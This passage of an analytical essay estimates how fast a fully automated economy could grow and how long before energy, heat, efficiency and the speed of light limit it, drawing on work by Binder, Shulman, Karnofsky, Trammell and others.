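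These resources shrink very slowly. About three galaxies leave the affectable universe each year, or one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 percent, and Ord argues that even a tiny improvement in safety or in the speed of ships would justify the delay. So the size of the reachable universe is no reason to hurry through the first few centuries. An economy that grew at 2 percent and took 1,500 years to use the Sun's output would lose almost nothing compared with one that took 117 years.

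### Whether new physics could remove the limit

This argument assumes that nothing can travel faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that physicists discovered relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear energy within roughly a century, and that later discoveries may change what seems possible, but they recommend planning with known physics. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* mentions the speculative possibility that strong gravity might change the shape of space enough for life or information to cross apparent boundaries, or to move into newly formed "baby universes". Nobody knows whether either is possible.

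To sustain 30 percent growth until it used the whole galaxy's output, a civilization would eventually need its frontier to move several thousand times faster than light. Even with instant travel, growth at that rate would take it from using the Sun's output to using the galaxy's in only about 96 years, and to using the output of the whole affectable universe in another 79.

Time dilation does not help either. Travellers moving close to light speed age less than people at home. Heyl calculates in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that a constantly accelerating rocket could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies within about 100 years as measured by its passengers, while billions of years would pass on Earth. The home economy's growth is measured in Earth time, so time dilation would not make the collectors reach other stars any sooner.

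Ord's figures for the outer boundary assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it weakened enough, the number of reachable galaxies might have no limit, and if it strengthened, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. But these effects would play out over billions of years, so they make no difference to 30 percent growth, which fails at 11 light years.

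The more serious challenge is that known physics allows energy sources other than starlight. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. By the formula for a stock of fuel, a mass equal to the Sun's, used that way, would support another 100 years of 30 percent growth without anyone leaving for another star. But building or finding a black hole and feeding it at will is far beyond existing engineering. Heat would probably end the growth sooner anyway. In the final year the economy would release twice as much power as the Milky Way, and even at 1,000 kelvins a sphere would need a radius of more than a light year to radiate it.

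## How fast an automated economy could grow

Most of these timetables assume growth of 30 percent a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth and not a forecast. The actual rate would depend on how quickly the machines could build copies of themselves and how much of their output people used for other things. If energy use doubled every year instead of every 2.6 years, it would take 13 years, not 35, to match the sunlight the Earth intercepts.

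The most detailed estimate of the rate comes from Damon Binder, whose solar power design set the limits for land and copper. His 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses statistics on how American industry works now to estimate how fast it could grow if robots and AI replaced every worker.

### What input-output tables record

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. For example, it might show how much electricity smelters need to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The latest detailed American table covers about 400 industries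 as of 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

In an economy that reinvests everything, output has only three uses. It can become an input to other products, replace worn-out capital or add new capital. If the whole economy grows at a continuous rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the capital that wears out, and K the capital an industry must own. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g, called the maximum reinvestment growth rate, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

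With a single industry, the equation can be solved with one division. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents' worth of factories and machines. That leaves 45 cents to invest. Dividing 0.45 by 0.75 gives a growth rate of 0.6 a year, so the economy doubles every 14 months.

### Why the answer is about a year

If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the American economy of 2017 could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Robots and computers cost little compared with wages. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 at car-industry volumes. Working around the clock, it would do $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. Adding the cost of robots and data centres to the model lengthens the doubling time only to 1.2 years, or to 2.1 years if both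 cost ten times as much.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to run them. People consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. In an economy growing at its maximum rate, construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent, so their cost matters little.

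The next table shows how several obstacles add up when factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row includes the obstacles from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Growth rate (continuous, per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
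| Delays of one month for equipment and six for structures | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption, by a standard economic model of saving | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Even in the last row, the economy grows 38 percent a year. But if factories kept their present hours, the same obstacles would lower the rate to 0.23, or 26 percent a year, which is slightly too slow to count as explosive.

### Delays, poorer ores and the end of fossil fuels

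A construction delay costs more in a fast-growing economy because the materials in an unfinished factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a simple model. If capital could grow at a rate a with no delay, but every new machine takes τ years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of six months, the economy's growth rate is 0.70 per year when a is 1 and 2.65 when a is 10, so making machines ten times as productive makes the economy grow less than four times as fast. A faster-growing economy gains more from shortening delays and less from improving its machines.

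Binder's six-month delay for structures looks achievable. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Materials also arrive gradually, so the average delay between their arrival and the plant's completion is only about half the construction time. Even with delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the economy would double in about a year and a half if it reinvested everything.

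Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly at first. Mining companies would need two to three times as much capital per tonne of copper or nickel over the first few doublings, and about 1.5 times as much for iron. Together these increases lower the growth rate by about 0.02. But Binder's estimates for ores stop at an economy ten times the present size, by which point the best remaining copper ores would contain only about 0.15 percent metal. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy near the limit of intercepted sunlight would be thousands of times larger than today's and would have to replace most copper with aluminium, so the 2017 data are of little use for estimating how fast it could grow.

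Energy is a bigger problem, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal at that scale would badly damage the climate. A fully electric economy avoids both problems but grows more slowly, because power plants need so much capital. At costs projected for 2030, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage is too little for factories that run all night.

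The table therefore understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. In its third row, doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, partly to represent a switch to renewable power, lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. If delays and consumption reduced the electric economy's growth by the same proportions as in the table, it would grow at a rate of 0.21 to 0.23 a year, or 23 to 26 percent. With present technology, a fully automated economy that stopped burning fossil fuels and let people consume a large share of its output might fall just short of explosive growth. To grow much faster, it would need either very high investment or cheaper clean power.

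### The slow first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to the right mix across 71 groups of industries, while keeping everyone's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, a planner decides which industries to expand, and each industry can produce only as much as its existing plants and suppliers allow.

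Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries. They are already large and need a lot of capital, so there is little spare capacity to redirect towards them. At present factory hours, the first doubling of utilities takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Running factories day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four years.

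Saving less has a surprisingly small effect. If half of output is invested and the average delay is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If 30 percent is invested and the delay is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Even a small group of investors could start the process. In a simpler version of the model, if they divert 0.1 percent of the economy's output into a self-reproducing robot sector, total output doubles after about twelve years. Diverting 13 percent shortens this to about five years.

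The slow start would delay reaching Earth's limits by three or four years, compared with a calculation that assumes annual doublings. This delay would be shorter if companies had built many robots and power plants before AI could do every job, which seems likely.

### Faster growth with known methods

Factories designed for robots would not need car parks, canteens or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, since the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out.

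Older production methods could also speed up growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but makes each factory take longer to reproduce. The maximum reinvestment growth rate of American production methods has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery.

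Combining such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central range of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months with everything reinvested. The estimates become less reliable the more they depart from real factories. Removing offices is a safe assumption, but nobody has tested how far engineers could cut the cost of every machine by making it less durable. An engineer who commented on the series estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a machine shop with everything a fifth of its normal size, because many industrial processes run faster at small scale. But ovens and electric motors do not scale down as well, and a miniature economy would eventually have to make full-sized goods.

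### Energy payback as a speed limit

If power sources have an energy payback time of T years, even an economy that used all its energy to build new ones could grow no faster than 1/T a year. In Binder's model of a solar-powered economy, the payback time for the whole electricity industry is 1.6 years with today's technology. That caps growth at 0.64 a year before counting anything else the economy needs.

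His design for rapid reproduction would take only about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. It combines the thin plastic panels with 1,000-kilometre power lines and iron-air batteries made mostly from iron ore. Each watt of average output takes 0.90 million joules to build: 0.15 million for panels, 0.17 million for storage and 0.57 million for cables, converters and transmission lines. A watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so the system generates that energy in 10.4 days. The time would fall to 4.3 days with the factories next to the panels and rise to 28 days with 3,000-kilometre power lines.

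Factories need energy to build as well. If they ran for decades, their share of the cost would be negligible, but rapid growth leaves little time to spread it over. Binder's estimate for the payback time, in days, is

T = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since growth cannot exceed 1/T, the fastest possible rate solves 154g² + 10.4g = 1. The answer is 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building plants raise that to 16 days. Across several designs, and with up to twelve days of delay at every step in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

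This limit applies only to the energy system. When Binder makes energy free in a version of the 2017 model without offices and other buildings for people, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year. The doubling time falls from about seven months to five and a half, and machine tools and steel become the constraint. To double in weeks, the economy would also have to make chips, robots and machinery much faster, and these have longer supply chains that are harder to analyse from basic physics. The solar design also relies on layered perovskite cells that nobody yet makes at that scale. The ten-day payback is therefore good evidence that energy need not prevent very fast growth, but only weak evidence that the whole economy could grow that fast.

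### Robots, nanotechnology and living things

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that robots and the factories that make them could initially double about once a year with present physical technology, which agrees with Binder's estimate. With nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of molecules, they think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. Both annual estimates assume full automation, so their agreement isn't evidence that it will happen.

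In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman cites living things as evidence that physics permits much faster replication. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in less than a day. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds rough figures of a week for insects and a couple of months for mice. Human populations grow by at most about 4 percent a year, which doubles them in 18 years. Wiblin suggests that these differences count against the comparison, because larger and more complicated organisms seem to reproduce more slowly and an industrial economy is extremely complicated.

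Shulman agrees that the pattern is real but attributes much of it to food and learning. Wild animals have to search for food, while farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger in six weeks than wild adult birds. People spend years learning before they can work, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto every new computer. The point about learning is convincing. The chicken is a weaker comparison because farms supply its feed, while an automated economy would have to produce its own energy. Energy production is currently the slowest part of such an economy to expand.

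Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* had a similar argument about solar panels. One treated today's payback time as a limit on growth, and another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles within days. Duckweed shows that a solar collector can copy itself that fast, but plants and algae do not generate electricity or carry it across a continent. In Binder's design, the equipment that does so accounts for most of the energy required.

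Shulman expects energy production eventually to double in about a month. In sunny places, the best solar cells already take only about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, and he thinks cutting the time needed to recover that energy by another factor of ten is well within physical limits. Binder gets a similar doubling time by specifying the materials for a design instead of extrapolating past progress.

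### What could hold growth back

Chip factories are among the most complicated things people build and might be the slowest part of the economy to copy. Shulman points out that customers could afford to fund faster expansion. A $30,000 AI chip that did the work of a professional earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. It could recover the full cost of that plant and equipment in one year by charging about 2.4 times as much, which buyers could easily afford if chips paid for themselves that quickly.

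Even with high prices, chipmaking equipment would take time to build. One company, ASML, supplies all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a model with 400 industries can hide a bottleneck this narrow inside a larger category. Manufacturers could make more chips of older designs, which need less specialised equipment, but those chips use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a web version of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, also warns that nobody knows how much computing a substitute for a human worker will need. Chip shortages seem more likely to delay the first few doublings than to slow all the later ones, because an automated economy could put much more effort into making the equipment.

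Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. Epoch AI also finds that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a surge of explosive growth even if some tasks still required people. But 20-fold growth is only a little more than four doublings, and the sunlight Earth intercepts would allow 13. Reaching that limit with a fixed human workforce would require automating all but about one task in 8,700. Binder expects machines to take over the last tasks by the time they would limit growth, which is plausible but adds an assumption about AI. Jobs that people prefer to have done by other people, such as singing, would not limit the output of steel or electricity.

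Erdil and Besiroglu count regulation among nine arguments against explosive growth. Shulman acknowledges that governments can slow construction, as in New York and San Francisco, where restrictions have raised housing prices to several times the cost of building. But he replies that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and that the pressure to permit construction grows with the profits. Binder told Forethought that competition makes restraint unstable. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year and one invested everything while the other invested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the other after two years.

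This argument works best against a ban by a single country. Countries that feared the consequences of growth could agree on limits, although each would need to trust the others or be able to check on them. Power plants and robot factories on the scale required would be hard to hide. Regulation could also slow growth without stopping it. An economy that doubled every three years instead of every year would reach Earth's limits decades later.

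Weak demand might slow growth in energy use long before physical limits do. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is three or four doublings. Reaching the limit of intercepted sunlight would take nearly ten more, and households seem unlikely to buy that many goods. The demand would have to come from uses with no obvious limit, such as computing, military competition or building industry in space.

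These replies show that the objections are not decisive, but they do not show that we should expect explosive growth. A reader who posted Forethought's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because the input-output tables measure how quickly factories could reproduce, while the likelihood depends on what AI can do and what people decide to build.

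### When growth keeps accelerating

A constant doubling time may be too cautious if automation succeeds, because inventions by a growing AI workforce could keep shortening it.

Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The thirteenth takes 23 days. Together, Earth's 13 doublings take

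3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) + 0.0625 = 5.7 years

If nothing limited the speed, the same pattern would complete the Sun's 44 doublings in just under six years, with the last 31 taking less than four months in total. Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total would never pass six years, however many more doublings there were.

That result is impossible because the last doublings would take about half an hour each, which is too little time to build a collector, let alone move it into position. A minimum doubling time of two weeks, close to Binder's limit for energy, would barely change the timeline on Earth but would lengthen the time to reach the Sun's output to 6.9 years. With a one-month minimum, it would take 8.3 years.

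Travel adds more delay. Messages would add very little, because light takes only about eight minutes to go from the Sun to the Earth, but collectors and machines move much more slowly. Mercury takes 88 days to circle the Sun, and equipment launched from it might need about as long to spread around the orbit. By the delay formula, machines that could double in two weeks without travelling would double every 50 days if each had to travel for three months before starting work.

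| Limit on speed in space | Years to intercepted sunlight | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Doubling takes at least two weeks | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Doubling takes at least one month | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Two weeks, plus three months of travel | 5.7 | 10 |
| Two weeks, plus one year of travel | 5.7 | 16 |
| Two weeks, plus five years of travel and construction | 5.7 | 38 |

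The five-year delay comes from Armstrong and Sandberg. Heat could be the tighter limit, since launching the material from Mercury might take about 14 years even if the collectors were very light. Reaching the Sun's output within ten years would require still lighter collectors or a lot of material from asteroids.

The acceleration is an assumption. Each doubling would have to be about 21 percent faster than the last, and no evidence shows that machine improvements would keep up that pace. However, the dates for Earth are not very sensitive to this assumption, because the first few doublings take up most of the 5.7 years. If the first doubling took four years instead of one, as in Binder's transition model, and the others took as long as before, Earth's 13 doublings would take 8.7 years.

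### When growth slows near a ceiling

Growth would probably slow down before it reached a ceiling. The sunniest land would fill up first, the remaining sites would be worse, and the economy would spend more on coping with heat. A logistic curve is the simplest way to describe this. If energy use E approaches a ceiling C, it grows at the rate

r × (1 − E / C)

where r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90 percent of its original rate. At half the ceiling it is 50 percent, and from there it declines towards zero.

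If an economy using 20 terawatts doubled every year, it would reach a ceiling of 6,000 terawatts, the output of solar panels on all land, in 8.2 years and then abruptly stop growing. On the logistic curve, with the same initial growth rate, it would be using only half that much power after 8.2 years. It would grow by more than 30 percent a year for the first 8.9 years, by which point it would be using 62 percent of the available power, and it would take nearly 15 years to reach 99 percent.

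So the economy takes much longer to approach the ceiling than the simple formula implies, but explosive growth ends at almost the same time. A real economy might grow less smoothly. It could slow earlier if people chose to protect the land or climate, or overshoot if damage appeared only after a delay, as it would with waste heat.

### Years to each ceiling in slow, central and fast cases

The final table combines these estimates and counts years from the date when AI and robots can do essentially all work. In the slow case, the economy first doubles in seven years and then grows 25 percent a year, which is close to the result for an electric economy with present technology and high consumption. In the central case, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, and each later doubling takes one. Keeping up that pace without fossil fuels would require much better solar or nuclear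 power than today's. The fast case uses the accelerating pattern, with a minimum doubling time of two weeks.

All three include a three-month travel delay in space, but none includes the slowdown that would occur if space industry were still small when growth on Earth ended. The column for constant 30 percent growth includes no delays.

| Ceiling | Constant 30% a year | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
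| Nuclear waste heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide (2,000 TW) | 18 | 25 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Solar panels on all land (6,000 TW) | 22 | 29 | 12 | 5.1 |
| All intercepted sunlight (174,000 TW) | 35 | 45 | 17 | 5.7 |
| The Sun's whole output | 117 | 146 | 53 | 10 |

The central case is the most useful guide to what full automation could do if people wanted rapid growth and solved the energy problem. The fast case needs several further technologies to succeed at almost the same time, and its estimate of ten years to reach the Sun's output is close to the physical minimum. How long growth could last on Earth depends far more on which case applies than on which physical limit is chosen. In the fast case, the economy would go from seriously overheating the planet to using as much power as all the sunlight that strikes it in only a year, leaving very little time to notice the problem and stop.

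## How much longer output could grow through efficiency

All of these timetables assume that energy use grows as fast as output. Output could grow for longer if the economy got more value from each unit of energy, as it has been doing for decades.

### What the present rate of improvement would add

Output equals energy use divided by energy intensity. If output grows at an annual rate g and energy intensity falls by a fraction d each year, energy use grows at a rate of

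(1 + g) × (1 − d) − 1

World output grew by 3.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2023, while energy demand grew by only 1.4 percent a year, according to Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of the progress report on the United Nations' energy goals. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) reports that energy intensity has fallen by around 30 percent over the past 25 years, or 1.4 percent a year. It fell by about 1 percent in 2024 and 1.8 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025). The IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025* (2025) gives the target for 2030 as a fall of 4 percent a year.

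The table shows how much difference these rates would make if output grew 30 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in energy intensity | Growth of energy use | Years to 2,000 TW | Years to intercepted sunlight | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 18 | 35 | 117 |
| 1.8% (2025) | 27.7% | 19 | 37 | 125 |
| 4% (target for 2030) | 24.8% | 21 | 41 | 138 |

If efficiency kept improving at its 2025 pace of 1.8 percent a year, an explosively growing economy would reach the Earth's limits only one to three years later. Efficiency would take 38 years to double at that pace, while output would double every 2.6 years. The same improvement would matter far more if output grew at today's rate of 3.1 percent a year. Energy use would then match the sunlight the Earth intercepts in about 730 years instead of about 300, although efficiency would have to rise some 600,000-fold by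 then.

Efficiency might improve faster in an economy that was rapidly replacing its machines and doing research. From 2010 to 2023, energy use grew a little less than half as fast as output. If that ratio held during explosive growth, energy use would grow about 13 percent a year and take 76 years to match the sunlight Earth intercepts. But by then each unit of energy would have to produce about 50,000 times as much as it does now. In the first few years, energy intensity could even rise, because an automated economy would shift towards construction and machinery, which need more energy per dollar than the shops and offices they would displace.

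### Efficiency as a finite multiplier

Suppose that the value produced per unit of energy can rise by a factor of M in total, and no further. Growth at a rate g then lasts longer by

ln M / ln(1 + g)

years. This is the same logarithm that made the size of the energy ceiling matter so little.

| Total gain in output per unit of energy | Years added at 2% | Years added at 30% | Years added at 100% |
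|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 349 | 26 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 698 | 53 | 20 |
| 10^12 times | 1,395 | 105 | 40 |
| 10^18 times | 2,093 | 158 | 60 |

With a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach the limit of intercepted sunlight in 61 years instead of 35. That date would be the same whether the gains came early or late. But once energy use stopped rising, all further growth would have to come from efficiency, and energy intensity would need to fall by 23 percent a year, about 13 times as fast as in 2025.

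### The room for improvement in computing

Computing probably has more room to improve than any other large use of energy. Forethought estimated in a March 2025 note that chips could do about a million times as many calculations per joule as they do now, and that better software could multiply the value of those calculations by about a trillion.

The limit for chips comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Erasing a bit of information turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into a single one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow that loss of disorder unless at least as much disorder appears somewhere else, so the computer has to release heat. The minimum is

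k × T × ln 2

joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can pay for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.

To turn this into a limit on useful work, Forethought considers arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding to 10 erasures per operation gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could grow by a factor of 3 million, which would take 57 years at 30 percent a year. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip could improve by only a factor of about 200, which would take 20 years at the same rate.

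Colder computers and reversible computing could each move this limit. A computer at 30 kelvins releases less heat per erasure, so it could do ten times as much computation per joule as one at room temperature. But it would need 10,000 times as much surface to radiate the same power, and a tenfold gain would extend growth by only nine years. Reversible computing could allow larger gains. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it does not have to erase anything and Landauer's limit does not apply. But it has to run slowly to waste little energy, and Forethought treats it as a possibility without estimating the gain.

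The software estimate is much less certain. It starts from human learning, which Forethought puts at 10^24 operations over a lifetime. Forethought guessed that OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10^29 operations to train. If each operation were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Forethought argues that software could also do far better than the brain, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and have to coordinate through language, and because evolution found the brain's design by blind search. It adds four to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for these reasons, bringing the total to between nine and fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve. The gap between the low and high ends equals 53 years of growth at 30 percent a year, and Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note.

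If both estimates were right, and output rose in proportion to efficiency, chips and software together would add about 158 years of growth. That is more than four times as long as energy use would take to match the sunlight Earth intercepts, so computing is the strongest case for growth through efficiency.

The assumption that output rises in proportion to efficiency is weak. Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude refer to training, and a company that trains a model with less energy does not necessarily need less to run it. More computing also does not produce proportionally more of what people want. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports that American AI computing capacity has grown by more than 200 percent a year, while the computing needed for a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Adjusted for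 quality, AI output has therefore grown by more than 2,000 percent a year, yet the world economy grew by about 3 percent in 2025. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, all twelve orders of magnitude would be used up in 25 years.

### Steel, aluminium and other physical goods

Heavy industry has far less room. Making iron means pulling oxygen out of ore, and chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for doing so, however clever the method. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. Reaching the minimum would add 2.6 years of growth at 30 percent. It would probably also slow growth down, because plants that waste less heat need more equipment, which takes longer to build. (Even for the solar power systems that an automated economy would run on, the minimum energy is only three or four times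 below what known methods need.)

Recycling aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. But an economy that doubles every 2.6 years would have little scrap compared with the metal it needs, so most of its aluminium would have to be made from ore.

Some other uses have more room for improvement. Better insulation can save most of the heat in a building, and moving goods between two places at the same height takes almost no energy in principle, since all of it goes into overcoming friction and air resistance. But the processes that are hardest to improve soon account for most of the energy used. If half of all energy went into processes whose efficiency can only double, and the other half into computing whose efficiency can rise without limit, energy use per unit of output could fall only to a quarter of its present level, assuming people want the two kinds of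 output in fixed proportions. That would allow five more years of growth. Even if the hard-to-improve processes took just 1 percent of energy at the start, the total gain would be 200-fold and would last 20 years. Data centres now use 0.3 percent of the world's energy, so the real starting point is closer to the opposite extreme, in which hard-to-improve processes use almost all the energy.

A millionfold gain in computing could therefore prolong growth by decades only if people were willing to take most of their added wealth as computing rather than houses, vehicles and machines. Some substitution seems likely, since a video call can replace a flight and a society of digital minds might want little besides computing. But much of the output in an industrial explosion is factories and power plants, which computing can't replace.

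### Whether value can grow without energy

The argument that efficiency cannot sustain growth for long has three premises:

- Energy use has a ceiling.
- Everything that people value takes some energy to produce.
- There is a maximum to the value that one unit of energy can produce.

If all three are true, output has a maximum, and the number of years compound growth takes to reach it depends on the logarithm of that maximum. Few people dispute the ceiling on energy use, and even a song or an idea takes some energy to produce and share. The disagreement is over whether there is a maximum to the value that a unit of energy can produce.

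Some readers of Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. History gives them some support, because much of the growth of the last two centuries came from new things rather than larger amounts of old ones. The economist Philip Trammell gave Epoch AI the example of a society that consumes nothing but horses. More horses make its members better off, but never as well off as a middle-class American today. If that is right, a limit on growth calculated in horses would have underestimated how well people could live.

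Karnofsky answers this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by working out what such goods would have to be worth. After 8,200 years of 2 percent growth, the economy could reach the necessary output if, for example, the market valued a single experience at 10^85 dollars, or 10^71 times the world's current annual output. He also imagines a year in which every second is as good as the best second of someone's life, and supposes, implausibly, that each of those seconds is worth the whole world's annual output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2 percent growth would still reach that level of output in about 9,000 years, and 30 percent growth would reach it in 680. Karnofsky's figure for 2 percent growth is 9,150 years, partly because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds only about a century.

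Karnofsky concedes that none of this proves growth must stop. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making a tonne of iron or erasing a bit, but not for producing a given amount of value, because people can change what they want. To prove that growth must stop, his side would have to show that human or digital preferences have an upper limit, and roughly where it is.

The other side has to show that value per unit of energy can rise quickly as well as far. For 30 percent annual growth to last 100 years while energy use stayed below intercepted sunlight, each unit of energy would have to become about 28 million times as valuable. The gains in computing make this hard to rule out. But after the first 35 years, new and better goods would have to raise output by 30 percent every year with no additional energy, and energy intensity has never fallen at close to the rate this would require. The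 finite-multiplier argument is therefore convincing over several centuries, because growth would exhaust even an enormous multiplier in that time, but over several decades it depends on facts about technology and taste that nobody knows.

### Why measured GDP can diverge from physical scale

A large multiple of today's output may also lack a definite meaning. Growth in real GDP, the inflation-adjusted measure, is the average growth rate of all goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, producing 1 percent more of it raises real GDP by 0.2 percent. Because these shares change over time, most statistical agencies regularly update the weights and link the results, a method called chain-weighting.

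Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again, atom for atom, in 2025. In one of them, inventions arrived in a different order, with the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Even with perfect measurement, the two countries could report different growth over the 75 years, because growth in a good's output counts for more when people are spending a lot on it. Depending on the order of events, the growth figure could be almost anything. The problem disappears only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good whether rich or poor, and people don't behave that way.

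Measured GDP could grow slowly even during an industrial explosion. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) describes an economy with two goods. At first it makes only the old good, and output grows 2 percent a year. Then machines automate everything and also make the new good possible. For 14 years productivity grows 30 percent a year, and people put all the gains into the new good, until they consume 66 units of it and one of the old. After that, production of the new good stops improving, while output of the old one doubles every year. Each doubling halves the old good's price, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Measured growth is therefore 100 percent divided by 67, or 1.5 percent a year, less than before automation. If the old good took energy to make, energy use could double every year in an economy that looked stagnant.

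In a comment on Trammell's example, the physicist Jess Riedel objected that the slowdown comes from assuming people quickly tire of the old good, not from automation or the new good. It is a version of what economists call Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving goods come to dominate spending. Riedel expects rapid GDP growth after full automation as long as some people have ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. This seems a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't refute Trammell's conclusion, because nobody knows what people would want if they were hundreds of times richer.

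Goods that become nearly free have the same effect. Trammell observes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that anyone can now call up as many copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He builds a model in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never speeds up. John Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean* similarly argues that whatever a technological revolution doesn't make cheaper will dominate the statistics afterwards. Keeping old prices fixed doesn't solve the problem. Riedel points out that if a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, valuing today's production at that price would give an absurd total. Nearly 10^21 transistors are made each year, and at that price they would be worth billions of times the whole world's output.

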